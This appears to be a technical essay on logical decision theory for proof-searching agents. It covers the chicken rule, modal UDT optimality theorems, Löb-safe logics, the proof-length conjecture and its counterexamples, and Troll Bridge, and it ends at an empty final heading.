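ZFC proves that PA is sound, so it proves that the chicken rule never fires for a PA agent, however many actions the agent has. For a fixed number of actions, a much weaker theory is enough. With two actions, the analyst can use PA+2, which has the consistency of PA+1 as an axiom. In general, PA+n is enough for n actions, but PA+(n − 1), if consistent, is not, because it would have to prove its own consistency.

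The same calculation applies to an agent that searches in ZFC. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* describes a sequence of theories that starts by adding Con(ZFC) to ZFC to get ZFC⁺, then adds Con(ZFC⁺) to get ZFC⁺⁺, and so on. An analyst needs ZFC⁺⁺ for a ZFC agent with two actions. The union of all these theories, ZFC^ω, covers a ZFC agent with any finite number of actions. But ZFC^ω still has a mechanically checkable set of axioms, so Gödel's theorem applies to it too, and an agent that searched in ZFC^ω would need an analyst with a stronger theory. One can continue the sequence through the infinite ordinals, up to a point where the combined theory no longer has a description in the language of ZFC.

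No theory in the sequence can prove that an agent using that same theory will choose correctly. This is a serious problem for a designer who wants the agent to prove everything the designer can prove, but less so for one who only wants a particular agent to take the ten. The payoffs in the five-and-ten problem follow from a few lines of source code, and PA is more than strong enough to derive them. The designer can therefore let the agent search for proofs in PA and analyse the agent in ZFC, without using a stronger theory.

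### Grounds for trusting PA

The analyst then has to believe ZFC, or at least the consistency statements about PA that the argument uses. Hilbert hoped to prove the consistency of strong theories in much weaker ones that deal only with finite strings of symbols. Gödel's theorem rules this out for PA, because if any part of PA proved PA's consistency, PA would prove it too.

In 1936, Gerhard Gentzen proved PA consistent in a different way. His system combines a weak theory of arithmetic with a strong principle of induction, which runs along an ordering much longer than the natural numbers. The system is neither weaker nor stronger than PA, and Gentzen argued that its methods are less open to doubt. A sceptic about PA might therefore accept his proof while rejecting the one in ZFC.

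As stated, however, Gentzen's theorem gives only Con(PA). By the table, Con(PA) is enough to show that the PA agent takes the ten if it checks the five first. It is also enough for the agent that acts on the first proof ruling out any action. But if Slepnev's agent checks the ten first, the analyst also needs the consistency of PA + Con(PA).

Experience is limited in the same way. Mathematicians have used PA for a long time without finding a contradiction, which is some evidence that PA is consistent. But that record cannot by itself support soundness. If PA is consistent, nobody will ever find a contradiction in PA + ¬Con(PA) either, yet that theory is unsound and the agent cannot rely on it.

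The better reason to trust PA is that we know what its axioms are about, and they appear to be true of the natural numbers. If they are, PA is sound, because the rules of inference preserve truth, and every consistency statement that the chicken rule needs follows from its soundness. The proof in ZFC makes this reasoning precise.

In a 1951 lecture quoted in *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, Gödel argued that anyone who perceives with certainty that a system's axioms are correct also perceives that they are consistent, which cannot be derived from the axioms themselves. So nobody can consistently claim both to see that the axioms are correct and that they contain all of mathematics. A designer who gives an agent PA because its axioms are true already accepts that PA is consistent, which the agent cannot prove.

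## An agent given stronger axioms

An agent that searches for proofs in PA lacks only the consistency statements that the analyst assumes, so an obvious remedy is to add them to its axioms. In late 2014, Fallenstein worked out how much this helps modal UDT, an agent that has no chicken rule and uses the best-payoff-first loop from Soares and Fallenstein's paper.

```
A:  for each payoff u, from best to worst:
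        for each action a, in a fixed order:
            if S proves (A = a → U = u), return a
    return the first action
```

"Modal" refers to provability logic, the logic of □. In the formula that describes the agent, A's action appears only inside □, so the formula has exactly one solution, up to provable equivalence.

*Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (Slepnev, posting as cousin_it, 2017) starts with the smallest example, a sentence A that is true exactly when □(A → O), where O is the desired outcome. (The post is dated 2017, but readers were discussing it in November 2014.) If O is A itself, A is true. If O is ¬A, A is equivalent to □⊥. These two cases correspond to the two orders in which an agent can try the bills in the five-and-ten problem.

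### The five-and-ten problem in both orders

Let S be PA and let the list of payoffs be 10, 5. Suppose first that A tries the ten before the five. PA proves each of these lines.

1. A = 10 → U = 10. *From the source code of U.*
2. □(A = 10 → U = 10). *D1.*
3. A = 10. *This is A's first check, and line 2 makes it succeed.*

The analyst doesn't need to assume anything, not even that PA is consistent. A proof of line 1 exists, so the oracle returns yes and A takes the ten.

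With Slepnev's explicit chicken rule, a sound S could never prove A = 10. Here PA proves it, so PA also proves A ≠ 5 and the spurious conditional "A = 5 → U = 10". Fallenstein pointed this out in a comment to cousin_it. In cousin_it's version, the agent finds this conditional because it collects every provable conditional before choosing the best. The spurious conditional is harmless because the agent already gets the best payoff. Fallenstein's corrected claim is that the agent either gets the best possible outcome or finds no spurious counterfactuals.

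Now suppose that A tries the five first. PA proves these lines.

1. (A = 5 → U = 10) ↔ A ≠ 5. *U pays 5 for the five, so the conditional holds only if A does not take it.*
2. □(A = 5 → U = 10) ↔ □(A ≠ 5). *From line 1, with D1 and D2.*
3. □(A ≠ 5) → A = 5. *By line 2, A's first check succeeds.*
4. □(A ≠ 5) → □(A = 5). *D3, then line 3 with D1 and D2.*
5. □(A ≠ 5) → □⊥. *PA would prove both A ≠ 5 and A = 5.*
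6. ¬□⊥ → A = 10. *If PA is consistent, the first check fails. The second, for "A = 10 → U = 10", succeeds.*

Conversely, an inconsistent PA proves everything, so the first check succeeds and A takes the five. Together these give

PA ⊢ (A = 10) ↔ ¬□⊥.

If PA is consistent, it therefore does not prove that A takes the ten, and the analyst has to assume Con(PA). A designer could avoid this by making A try the ten first, but would need to know already which bill is better to choose that order.

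Demski explains in a comment under the same post why the loop doesn't need a chicken rule. If S proves that A does not take some action, S also proves that this action leads to the best payoff, which gives A a reason to take it. The loop matches Slepnev's rule exactly if the list of payoffs starts with one that U never returns, such as 20. A proof that an action leads to 20 then amounts to a proof that A does not take it, as with Benson-Tilsen's infinite first guesses, so A's first pass is the chicken rule. The analyst then needs ¬□□⊥ if A tries the ten first, just as for Slepnev's agent. PA's unconditional proof of A = 10 worked only because the list contained no payoff above 10.

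### What a true axiom can add

PA is strong enough for the agent to choose well in the five-and-ten problem, but not in the following problem. If PA is consistent, the left envelope contains 10 and the right envelope contains 5. Otherwise, the amounts are swapped. A searches for proofs in PA and tries the left envelope first.

If PA is inconsistent, A's first check succeeds and it takes the left envelope. PA proves this, so it also proves that if A takes the right envelope, PA is consistent and A gets 5. Therefore, if A reaches its last check, which looks for a proof that the right envelope pays 5, that check will succeed.

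It does get that far, assuming that PA is sound. A proof that the left envelope pays 10 would show that if A takes it, PA is consistent. But PA already proves that A takes it if PA is *inconsistent*, so PA would prove its own consistency. If A stopped at a proof that the right envelope pays 10 or that the left one pays 5, it would take that envelope, and the proved payoff would be wrong. So A takes the right envelope and gets 5, with a proof of what that envelope pays and no proof about the left one.

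With Con(PA) as an additional axiom, A proves at once that the left envelope pays 10, and takes it.

### Fallenstein's optimality theorem

Fallenstein's theorem covers every *provably extensional* decision problem. A decision problem is a world program with a slot for an agent, and it is provably extensional if PA proves that any two agents that take the same action in it get the same payoff. This definition makes Slepnev's informal idea of a fair problem precise.

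A problem has this property automatically if the world only runs the agent and does not refer to what is provable about it. The envelope problem qualifies because the envelopes' contents depend on PA and not on the agent. By contrast, a world could pay 10 if PA *proves* that the agent takes the ten, and nothing otherwise. In that world, a program that always takes the ten gets 10. A program that takes the ten if and only if PA is consistent also takes it, but gets nothing.

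The existing notation can already describe an agent given a new axiom φ. PA + φ proves P exactly when PA proves φ → P, so "PA + φ proves P" can be written as □(φ → P). Both φ and the competing agents must be expressible in provability logic.

**Theorem.** For every provably extensional problem there is a true sentence φ such that modal UDT, searching for proofs in PA + φ, gets the best payoff any agent can get in that problem.

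For the proof, let f(a) be the payoff of a program that always takes action a. Let φ be the conjunction, over all actions a, of the statements "the program that always takes a gets f(a)". Let a\* be an action that maximizes f, and let u\* = f(a\*).

1. No agent gets more than u\*. Every agent takes some action a, so by extensionality it gets f(a). *This uses the soundness of PA, because extensionality is a theorem of PA and here it has to be true.*
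2. PA + φ proves "A = a\* → U = u\*". If A takes a\*, it takes the same action as the program that always takes a\*, so it gets the same payoff. By φ, that payoff is u\*. *This uses neither soundness nor the truth of φ.*
3. A's search therefore stops at a\* and u\*, if not before. It takes some action a for which PA + φ proves "A = a → U = u", with u at least as high as u\*. *Again, no assumption.*
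4. U pays u. *This uses both assumptions. PA is sound and φ is true, so everything PA + φ proves is true, and A does take a.*
5. By step 1, u is u\*.

A false φ breaks step 4. If φ is ⊥, the agent can prove every statement and takes whichever action it tries first. A false axiom can also do harm without causing a contradiction. For example, the agent that searched in PA + ¬Con(PA) and chose between payoffs of 5, 7 and 10 got 7.

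The φ in this proof lists the utility of every action. A designer who could write it down could skip the proof search and program the best action directly, so the theorem in this form gives little guidance on how to build an agent. But it does show that the agent fails on these problems only because it lacks some true axioms, not because its proof search is flawed.

### No axiom works for every problem

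The theorem has to let φ depend on the problem. A LessWrong user called drnickbone had argued that every decision theory fails on some fair problem, and Fallenstein formalised the argument in provability logic. For any agent T, there is an "evil" world that computes which action T takes in that same problem. It gives 5 to an agent that takes the same action as T and 10 to an agent that takes a different one. The problem is provably extensional, because the world refers to the agent being tested only by running it. T gets 5, and a program that always takes some other action gets 10.

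Let T be modal UDT searching in PA, with two actions. PA proves that T's action matches the world's calculation, so it proves that T gets 5 whatever T does. T therefore never receives the payoff of 10, and its first pass is again the chicken rule. If ¬□□⊥ is true, neither check succeeds, so T moves on to the payoff of 5 and takes the first action.

PA+2 proves ¬□□⊥, so it also proves that T takes the first action. Modal UDT searching in PA+2 therefore proves that the second action yields 10. If PA+2 is sound, this agent finds no misleading proof earlier, so it takes the second action and gets 10. But it is a different agent from T and has its own evil problem, on which it gets 5.

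How much this counts against T depends on what T is compared with. If T had returned the other action, the world's calculation of T's action would have changed too, and T would still have got 5. T does worse only than other programs put in its place, which is the comparison the optimality theorem makes. Those programs also have an advantage, because one that always takes the second action has, in effect, the answer to a question about T that PA cannot settle.

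### Consistency statements are enough

Following a suggestion by Paul Christiano, Fallenstein proved a more useful version in *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*. For any modal agent T and any provably extensional problem, if φ is true and PA + φ proves which action T takes and what payoff it gets, then modal UDT searching in PA + φ does at least as well as T.

This proof differs from the earlier one only in its second step. Suppose T takes action t and gets v. PA + φ proves that if A takes t, it does what T does and so gets v. A's search stops at this result or sooner, and any result it finds sooner has a payoff at least as high. Because PA is sound and φ is true, A gets the payoff it has proved. The agent now needs to know only how one competitor does, rather than the payoff of every action.

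According to a comment under the same post, Fallenstein and Herreshoff simplified this further by removing the need to choose a special φ. Any sentence built only from ⊥, □ and the ordinary logical connectives is equivalent, in PA, to some combination of □⊥, □□⊥ and so on. The axiom ¬□ⁿ⊥ refutes all of these with n boxes or fewer, so a large enough n settles the sentence. The comment credits the result to a textbook by the logician George Boolos. The n required depends on how deeply the problem nests its references to provability.

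For every provably extensional problem, modal UDT searching in PA+n gets the best payoff for all sufficiently large n. The axioms that PA+n adds to PA are the same statements an analyst needs to show that Slepnev's chicken rule never fires. According to the comment, Fallenstein also checked that the result should hold for a modal agent with an explicit chicken rule.

This answers the complaint about the first version of the theorem. A designer only needs to believe that PA is sound and choose a large n, and does not have to know how much utility each action yields. The evil problems remain, because each n gives a different agent, and each agent has its own evil problem for which its n is too small.

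### Worlds that predict the agent

The optimality theorems do not cover worlds that refer to what is provable about the agent. Soares and Fallenstein expect this problem to arise when other agents in the environment search for proofs about what UDT will do. The agent may then have no proof that any action leads to a good outcome.

Patrick LaVictoire found two simple worlds, each with actions *a* and *b*, that no modal agent can win together. The first gives the agent 10 if PA proves that the agent takes *a* in that world, and nothing otherwise. The second does the same for *b*. Each is easy to win separately, since a program that always takes *a* wins the first and a program that always takes *b* wins the second.

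A modal agent's action depends only on what PA proves. If PA is inconsistent, it proves every sentence, so the agent takes the same action in both worlds. PA can prove this conditional. If the agent won in both worlds, PA would prove that it takes a in one and b in the other, and would therefore prove that PA is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, a consistent PA does not prove that. Giving the agent stronger axioms φ does not help, because □(φ → P) is also true whenever PA is inconsistent.

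A comment under *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* claims that a single agent can win both worlds if they use a stronger theory to predict it. The comment conjectures more generally that with N actions, and N worlds that use PA+M to predict the agent, an agent can win them all exactly when M is at least N − 1.

For modal agents as LaVictoire and Fallenstein define them, this seems wrong. Suppose an agent wins both worlds when the worlds use PA+100. Then PA+100 proves that the agent takes a in the first world, and PA can check that proof, so PA proves that the first world pays 10. PA likewise proves that the second world pays 10. A modal agent distinguishes worlds only by what is provable about their payoffs, so PA proves that the agent takes the same action in both. But PA+100 proves that it takes a in one and b in the other. So if PA+100 is consistent, no modal agent wins both worlds.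 The same argument holds for any number in place of 100.

Jessica Taylor's post is about an *escalating* version of modal UDT, whose first search uses PA+1, whose second uses PA+2, and so on. Each search can assume that the earlier theories are consistent, so it can prove that the earlier searches failed. LaVictoire had conjectured that a predictor with a theory stronger than any of the agent's would always predict such an agent correctly, and that the agent would choose the best action given a correct prediction. Taylor refuted both parts for an agent that has two actions, α and β, and tries α first.

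In Taylor's first world, taking β yields 5. Taking α yields 10 if PA+100 proves that the agent takes β, and 0 otherwise. The agent first searches for a proof that α yields 10. If it found one, it would take α, and it would get 10 only if PA+100 had falsely proved that it takes β. A proof that β yields 10, or that α yields 5, would also lead the agent to take an action whose proved payoff was wrong. So if these theories are sound, the agent takes β because it finds a proof that β yields 5.

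PA+100 does not prove that the agent takes β. If PA+100 were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that the agent takes β. PA+1 could confirm this, so the agent's first search would find a proof that α pays 10, and the agent would take α. PA proves that if PA+100 is inconsistent, the agent takes α. So if PA+100 proved that the agent takes β, it would also prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out if PA+100 is consistent.

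The second world swaps the payoffs for α, which now pays 0 if PA+100 proves that the agent takes β, and 10 otherwise. If the first search found a proof that α pays 10, the agent would take α, and PA+1 would prove that it does. PA+1 would then prove that PA+100 does not prove that the agent takes β, and hence that PA+100 is consistent. PA+1 is far too weak to prove that. The agent again takes β and gets 5, while a program that always takes α gets 10.

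An agent whose first search used PA+101 would get the 10 in this world. Let Q be the sentence "if the agent takes α, it gets 10", and suppose PA+101 proves Q. The agent then takes α, and PA+100 proves that it does. If PA+100 is consistent, it does not also prove that the agent takes β, so Q is true. This argument can be formalized in PA+101, which has the consistency of PA+100 as an axiom. By Löb's theorem, PA+101 proves Q. But the agent would still fail in the same way in a world that used PA+200 to predict it.

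Taylor suggests giving the predictor all true sentences that say every number passes some mechanical check. "No number codes a proof of P" has this form, so such a predictor could always predict modal UDT. But no program can list these sentences, so the suggestion replaces the predictor's theory with another oracle.

### The assumption moves up a level

Adding Con(PA) to the agent's axioms does not let it prove that it takes the ten, because the new theory, PA+1, makes it a different program, as with Slepnev's agent. If the new agent tries the five first, all six lines of the earlier derivation apply to it, with □ now meaning provability in PA+1. It takes the ten if and only if PA+1 is consistent, and a consistent PA+1 does not prove its own consistency. The optimality theorem doesn't avoid this problem, since its fourth step assumes that the theorems of PA + φ are true.

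Instead of moving up through PA+1, PA+2 and so on, we can use the diagonal lemma to write down a theory whose axioms are PA and the statement that this very theory is consistent. But this theory proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent. An agent that used it would take whichever bill it tried first, which here is the five.

### Weakening the logic so that Löb's theorem fails

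Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, takes the opposite approach and removes one of the conditions behind Löb's theorem. He reads the box as what a reasoner believes or knows. The standard logics of belief include the axiom that the reasoner does not believe a contradiction. They also have a counterpart of D1, by which the reasoner believes every theorem, including this axiom. If Löb's theorem holds for belief, the reasoner then believes a contradiction, which the axiom rules out. Ahrenbach says that such a logic "crashes", and shows that four well-known logics of knowledge and belief crash once they allow self-referential sentences.

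His remedy is to give up positive introspection, the counterpart of D3, under which a reasoner who believes P also believes that it believes P. He also drops negative introspection, under which a reasoner who does not believe P believes that it does not believe P, because keeping it would bring positive introspection back.

In his two logics, knowledge is true and implies belief, beliefs are consistent, and every theorem is known. The first logic adds that the reasoner believes P only if it does not believe that it doesn't know P. The second adds a weaker requirement, that the reasoner believes P only if it does not *know* that it doesn't know P. Such a reasoner can accept its own consistency as an axiom, which seems to be what the proof-searching agent lacked.

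However, D3 holds for an agent that searches for proofs in PA, whatever logic the designer prefers, because it is a fact about provability in PA. To use Ahrenbach's proposal, we would have to replace the proof search with some other way of forming beliefs.

Suppose we do, and let the agent try the five first. It takes the five if it believes "if I take the five, I get ten", which amounts to believing that it will not take the five. Let Y be the sentence "the agent takes the ten". Then Y is equivalent to "the agent does not believe Y". This is one of the self-referential sentences that Ahrenbach says a logic for reflective agents must handle. Write BY for "the agent believes Y" and KY for "the agent knows Y". Both of his logics prove the following lines.

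1. KY → ¬BY. *What is known is true, and Y is equivalent to ¬BY.*
2. KY → BY. *Knowledge implies belief.*
3. ¬KY. *From lines 1 and 2.*
4. K¬KY and B¬KY. *Every theorem is known, and therefore believed.*
5. ¬BY. *By line 4, the agent does not meet either logic's requirement for believing Y.*
6. Y. *Line 5 is what Y is equivalent to.*
7. KY. *Line 6 is a theorem, so the agent knows it.*

Lines 3 and 7 contradict each other. The derivation never uses Löb's theorem or positive introspection, so blocking Löb's theorem does not make these logics safe for this agent. Ahrenbach uses small models to show that Löb's theorem fails in these logics, but the models contain no self-referential sentences. He leaves open how agents built on these logics would play the prisoner's dilemma.

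The contradiction goes away if we drop knowledge and keep only three principles for belief: the agent believes every theorem, it believes what follows from its beliefs by "if P, then Q", and it does not believe contradictions. But these principles no longer determine what the agent does. It may take the ten without believing that it will, or take the five while believing that it will take the ten. In PA, ruling out the second case requires both consistency and D3, which turns a proof of A ≠ 5 into a proof of A = 5.

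## Payoffs that depend on what the agent's theory proves

In the five-and-ten problem, the chicken rule keeps a sound theory from proving a wrong payoff. PA can prove the right payoff for each action, so also proving a wrong one would rule that action out. Fallenstein altered the problem so that PA cannot prove the right payoff for the ten. Modal UDT then takes the five, even though PA is still sound and rules out neither bill.

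### A ten that pays nothing if PA rules out taking it

In the altered problem, taking the five always pays 5. Taking the ten pays 0 if PA proves that the agent does not take the ten, and 10 otherwise.

```
U:  if A = 10 and PA proves A ≠ 10, return 0
    if A = 10, return 10
    if A = 5, return 5
```

The exception looks harmless. If PA is sound and an agent takes the ten, PA has not proved that the agent doesn't take it, so the agent gets 10. For a program that always takes the ten, we need only assume that PA is consistent.

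Let A be modal UDT searching in PA. It goes through the payoffs 10, 5 and 0 in that order and tries the ten before the five at each payoff. Let W be the sentence A = 10 → □(A ≠ 10). From the source code of U, PA proves that W is equivalent to "if A takes the ten, U pays 0".

1. A = 5 → U = 5. *From the source code of U. A's search therefore stops at this conditional, if not before.*
2. A = 10 → (□(A = 10 → U = 10) or □(A = 10 → U = 5)). *By line 1, only these two checks can make A take the ten.*
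3. □W → □(A = 10 → U = 0). *From the source code of U, with D1 and D2.*
4. □W → (A = 10 → □(A ≠ 10)). *By lines 2 and 3, PA would prove two payoffs for the ten.*

Line 4 is □W → W, so by Löb's theorem PA proves W. It therefore proves that the ten pays 0.

To show that A takes the five, the analyst needs one more step. If PA proved A ≠ 10, A's first check would succeed and A would take the ten. PA could prove that too, so it would be inconsistent. Together with W, this means that A takes the ten only if PA is inconsistent. Conversely, an inconsistent PA makes the first check succeed, so

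PA ⊢ (A = 10) ↔ □⊥.

An analyst who assumes Con(PA) can conclude that A takes the five. If A tries the five first, it takes the ten exactly when PA is consistent but proves its own inconsistency. To conclude that A takes the five in this case, the analyst also has to assume that PA does not prove its own inconsistency (¬□□⊥).

In Demski and Garrabrant's example, PA proves that taking the ten pays 0 because it proves that the agent does not take the ten. Here, if PA is consistent, it has no proof that A does not take the ten. It instead proves the payoff by deriving what could have led A to take the ten.

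An explicit chicken rule would not help. It would also make A take the ten when PA proves A ≠ 10, but U is 0 in that case anyway.

### Imagined worlds with extra numbers in them

Fallenstein explains the failure in terms of models. A model of PA is any structure in which PA's axioms hold. The ordinary natural numbers are one model, and others contain additional, nonstandard elements. By Gödel's completeness theorem, PA proves a sentence exactly when the sentence is true in every model of PA. So PA proves "A = 10 → U = 0" exactly when U returns 0 in every model in which A returns 10.

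Modal UDT can then be read as an agent that imagines many possible worlds, one for each model. To evaluate an action, it checks whether all the worlds in which it takes that action give the same payoff. Most of these worlds are impossible, because the agent is a fixed program that takes only one action. The chicken rule, or the first pass of modal UDT's search, ensures that each action has at least one such world.

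Fallenstein's point is that the chicken rule makes A take the ten only in certain nonstandard models. With the ordinary numbers, no number codes a proof of A ≠ 10, and A takes the five. In some other models, a nonstandard element meets the arithmetical definition of a code for such a proof. □(A ≠ 10) is true in those models, so the chicken rule applies and A takes the ten.

The original five-and-ten problem has the same odd feature. If A tries the five first, it takes the five only in models where PA is "inconsistent". This does no harm because U returns 5 for the five in those models too. The altered U also depends on what PA proves. In every model where A takes the ten, U finds a nonstandard "proof" that A won't take it, and returns 0. So A judges the ten only by models that contain such a "proof", although no actual proof exists.

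### Whether this failure matters

An agent that searches in PA fails on both its evil problem and the altered five-and-ten problem. Fallenstein argues that the second failure is worse, because it seems that *this* agent would have got 10 by taking the ten. On the evil problem, the agent does worse than other programs would in its place, but it would have got no more by acting differently.

In *Third-person counterfactuals*, Fallenstein had proposed that an onlooker use the payoffs PA proves for an agent's actions to judge whether the agent could have done better. If PA proves exactly one payoff for each action, the problem is "fully informative", and modal UDT always takes an action that is best by this standard. If PA leaves a payoff open, the onlooker has a warning that the agent may do badly. In the envelope problem, for example, PA proves nothing about what the left envelope pays.

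The altered problem has no such warning sign, because PA proves exactly one payoff for each bill, 0 for the ten and 5 for the five. The agent's choice is correct by these payoffs. The onlooker makes the same mistake as the agent, because both use the conditionals that PA proves.

The optimality theorem does not apply here, because it covers only provably extensional problems. Fallenstein suspected that the altered problem is not one of these but had not tried to prove it. The two search orders provide a proof. Adding the axiom □□⊥ to PA+1 gives a consistent theory if PA+1 is consistent. This theory proves that the version of A that tries the five first takes the ten and gets 0, and that a program that always takes the ten gets 10. So PA cannot prove that the two programs get the same payoff whenever they take the same action.

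A stronger theory can still help. Suppose A searches in PA+1 and tries the ten first, while U still checks only what PA proves. If PA+1 proves "the ten pays 10", A takes the ten at its first check, and PA can prove that it does. If PA is consistent, it does not also prove the opposite, so the ten pays 10. PA+1 can carry out this argument because it has Con(PA) as an axiom, so by Löb's theorem it proves that the ten pays 10, and A takes the ten and gets 10.

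But this works only because A's theory is stronger than the one U checks. If U checked what PA+1 proves, the original derivation would apply again with □ meaning provability in PA+1. Fallenstein notes that each stronger theory has a problem of this kind.

### The proof-length conjecture

Provable conditionals are unreliable as counterfactuals because PA sometimes proves the wrong ones. At a Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop on decision theory, Garrabrant suggested a way to identify at least some of the right ones. He conjectured that if the shortest proof of "φ → ψ" is much shorter than the shortest proof of "φ → not ψ", then ψ is a legitimate counterfactual consequence of φ.

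This looks promising for the five-and-ten problem. PA can prove "if A takes the ten, U pays 10" directly from a line of U's source code. A proof that the ten pays 0 must first show that A takes the five, which may take much longer.

Garrabrant left the conjecture informal on purpose. He did not define "much shorter" exactly, and he did not fix a proof system, so proof length is not exactly defined either. He also left "legitimate counterfactual consequence" undefined. It refers to judgements that people seem to share, such as the judgement that the second box in Newcomb's problem would be empty if one took both boxes. The conjecture gives only a sufficient condition, so it may not cover every counterfactual. Most people at the workshop thought it could not be right, but they failed to find a good counterexample and began calling it the "trolljecture".

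Sam Eisenstat then found one, and *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a simplified version.

```
U:  if A = 1 and PA is consistent, return 10
    if A = 1 and PA is inconsistent, return 0
    otherwise return 5

A:  if PA proves (A = 1 → U = 10), return 1
    otherwise return 2
```

A needs to search only for a proof that action 1 pays 10. Action 2 clearly pays 5, so if A has no such proof, it has no reason to look further. PA proves the following lines.

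1. A = 1 → □(A = 1 → U = 10). *From the source code of A.*
2. A = 1 → □(A = 1). *The check succeeded, and PA can prove that it did.*
3. A = 1 → □(U = 10). *From lines 1 and 2.*
4. A = 1 → □¬□⊥. *U pays 10 only if PA is consistent.*
5. A = 1 → □⊥. *By Gödel's second theorem, which PA can prove of itself, a PA that proves its own consistency is inconsistent.*
6. A = 1 → U = 0. *From line 5 and the source code of U.*

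So PA proves that action 1 has payoff 0. It does not also prove that action 1 has payoff 10, provided that PA is consistent. If it did, A would take action 1, PA would prove that A takes action 1, and PA would also prove two different payoffs for that action. A therefore takes action 2 and gets 5.

A proof that exists is "much shorter" than one that doesn't, by any definition of the phrase. The conjecture therefore implies that A would have got 0 by taking action 1 and, by line 5, that PA would then have been inconsistent. But PA is consistent, and it is hard to see how a program's output could change that, so the natural view is that A would have got 10.

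Eisenstat argues that the proof contains a step we would not accept in ordinary counterfactual reasoning. Line 1 infers from A's action that its proof search succeeded. This is logically valid, but it reasons backwards from effect to cause, since the search caused the action. Eisenstat makes this point in reply to the possible objection that our intuitions shouldn't count against the conjecture because there is no natural view about such a strange case.

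Eisenstat compares this with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. To predict what would happen if we set a variable to some value, we delete the arrows that lead into it. The change then affects only what comes after the variable. Eisenstat's example shows that we don't yet have a good counterpart of this operation for logic.

Eisenstat also considered a defence of PA, that counterfactuals may depend on what the reasoner knows, and a reasoner confined to PA does not know that PA is consistent. But such a reasoner should have no opinion about whether action 1 would yield 10 or 0, and PA proves the less plausible of the two.

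Fallenstein pointed out that the altered five-and-ten problem also refutes the conjecture, since PA proves that the ten pays 0 and does not prove that it pays 10. Eisenstat's U differs in that it depends on whether PA is consistent and not on anything PA proves about A, so the problem is provably extensional and the optimality theorem applies. An agent that searches in PA+1 proves from the source code of U that action 1 pays 10, and takes that action.

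Eisenstat also describes a version in which both proofs exist, because a defender of the conjecture might dismiss the comparison between a proof and no proof as a technicality. Suppose A considers only proofs up to length n. The argument that action 1 pays 0 still works, and the length of the proof grows only with the logarithm of n. PA can now also prove that action 1 pays 10, because it can trace A's whole search and prove that A takes action 2. Any such proof must be longer than n, since A would otherwise find it and take action 1. The misleading proof that action 1 pays 0 is therefore much shorter than any proof that it pays 10.

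### A second version of the conjecture

LaVictoire tried to repair the idea in *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*, after discussions with Jonathan Lee and Holger Dell. The new version adds the assumptions we want to keep. In Eisenstat's example, we would ask what follows if A takes action 1 *and* PA is consistent. These premises contradict what PA can prove, so every conclusion can be proved from them. LaVictoire compares the lengths of the proofs and assigns a conclusion a number near 1 if it has a short proof and its negation has only a long one.

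From these premises, "U pays 10" can be proved in a few steps, since it is almost a line of U's source code. The proof of "U pays 0" is longer because it has to use Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The new version therefore gives the natural answer.

The numbers cannot get very close to 0 or 1 if the premises lead quickly to a contradiction, because a contradiction gives fairly short proofs of everything. LaVictoire thought this might be an advantage. A mathematician can say a good deal about what mathematics would be like if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, because refuting that supposition takes a very long proof. It is much harder to say anything about suppositions that can be refuted in a few lines.

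The new version failed too. An update to LaVictoire's post credits Eisenstat with another counterexample. In the discussion of *a new proposal for logical counterfactuals*, Eisenstat said the counterexample wasn't deep, because it is easy to generate statements that are hard to evaluate. This suggests a general weakness in the approach, because the length of a proof partly reflects how much calculation a statement requires, which may have nothing to do with what would have happened.

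### Troll Bridge

Eisenstat's counterexample became better known as a story about a bridge. Demski's post *Troll Bridge* credits the results to Eisenstat and, tentatively, the story to Benson-Tilsen. An agent wants to cross a bridge with a troll under it. The troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, such as unsound logic. The agent can instead go through the stream. The payoff is 10 for crossing safely, 0 for taking the stream and −10 for an explosion. In the logical version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent.

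```
U:  if A = cross and PA is inconsistent, return −10
    if A = cross, return 10
    otherwise return 0

A:  if PA proves (A = cross → U = 10), cross
    if PA proves (A = cross → U = 0), cross
    otherwise stay
```

This A is a shortened version of an agent that looks for the highest payoff it can prove for any action. Let X be the sentence "A = cross → U = −10". PA proves these lines.

1. A = cross → (□(A = cross → U = 10) or □(A = cross → U = 0)). *From the source code of A.*
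2. □X → (A = cross → □(A ≠ cross)). *PA would prove two payoffs for crossing.*
3. □(A ≠ cross) → □(A = cross). *If PA rules out crossing, A's first check succeeds, and PA can prove that it does.*
4. □X → (A = cross → □⊥). *From lines 2 and 3.*
5. □X → (A = cross → U = −10). *If PA is inconsistent and A crosses, the troll blows up the bridge.*

Line 5 has the form □X → X, so by Löb's theorem PA proves X, which says that crossing yields −10. If PA is consistent, it proves no better payoff for crossing, so A stays and gets 0. An analyst who trusts PA knows that the troll will never act, so a program that always crossed would get 10.

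Demski's post infers the inconsistency of PA directly from two payoffs for crossing, and readers supplied line 3 in the comments. Another reader noticed that the post applies Löb's theorem while still supposing that the agent crosses, which is not valid in general. If we could always derive P → Q from P → (□Q → Q), we could take □Q → Q as P and derive (□Q → Q) → Q for every sentence Q, which PA does not prove. The lines above avoid the problem because "A = cross" is part of X, so they apply Löb's theorem under no remaining supposition.

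Demski returned to the problem in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), where a reader raised a different objection to the derivation. The reader argued that if PA is consistent, we cannot suppose that it proves X, and that the same abuse of Löb's theorem would show that crossing implies 1 = 2. Demski replied that in ordinary logic we can suppose anything in order to see what follows. The argument for 1 = 2 also fails at one step. Suppose PA proves that crossing implies 1 = 2, and suppose the agent crosses. It follows that PA *proves* 1 = 2, but Löb's theorem requires us to derive 1 = 2 itself. The corresponding step is valid in the bridge problem, because the troll makes the payoff −10 if PA is inconsistent.

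Changing the details of A's program does not necessarily defeat the argument. One reader pointed out that the argument fails if the last line of A is "otherwise cross", because that agent would always cross. But if A also looks for payoffs for staying, it will find a proof that staying pays 0 and stop, so it never reaches its last line. Demski worked through this case, and the reader agreed that the derivation succeeds. For agents that reach a default of crossing, Demski suggests a troll that also blows up the bridge when the agent crosses by default, though without checking the new proof in detail.

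### Is it a mistake to stay off the bridge?

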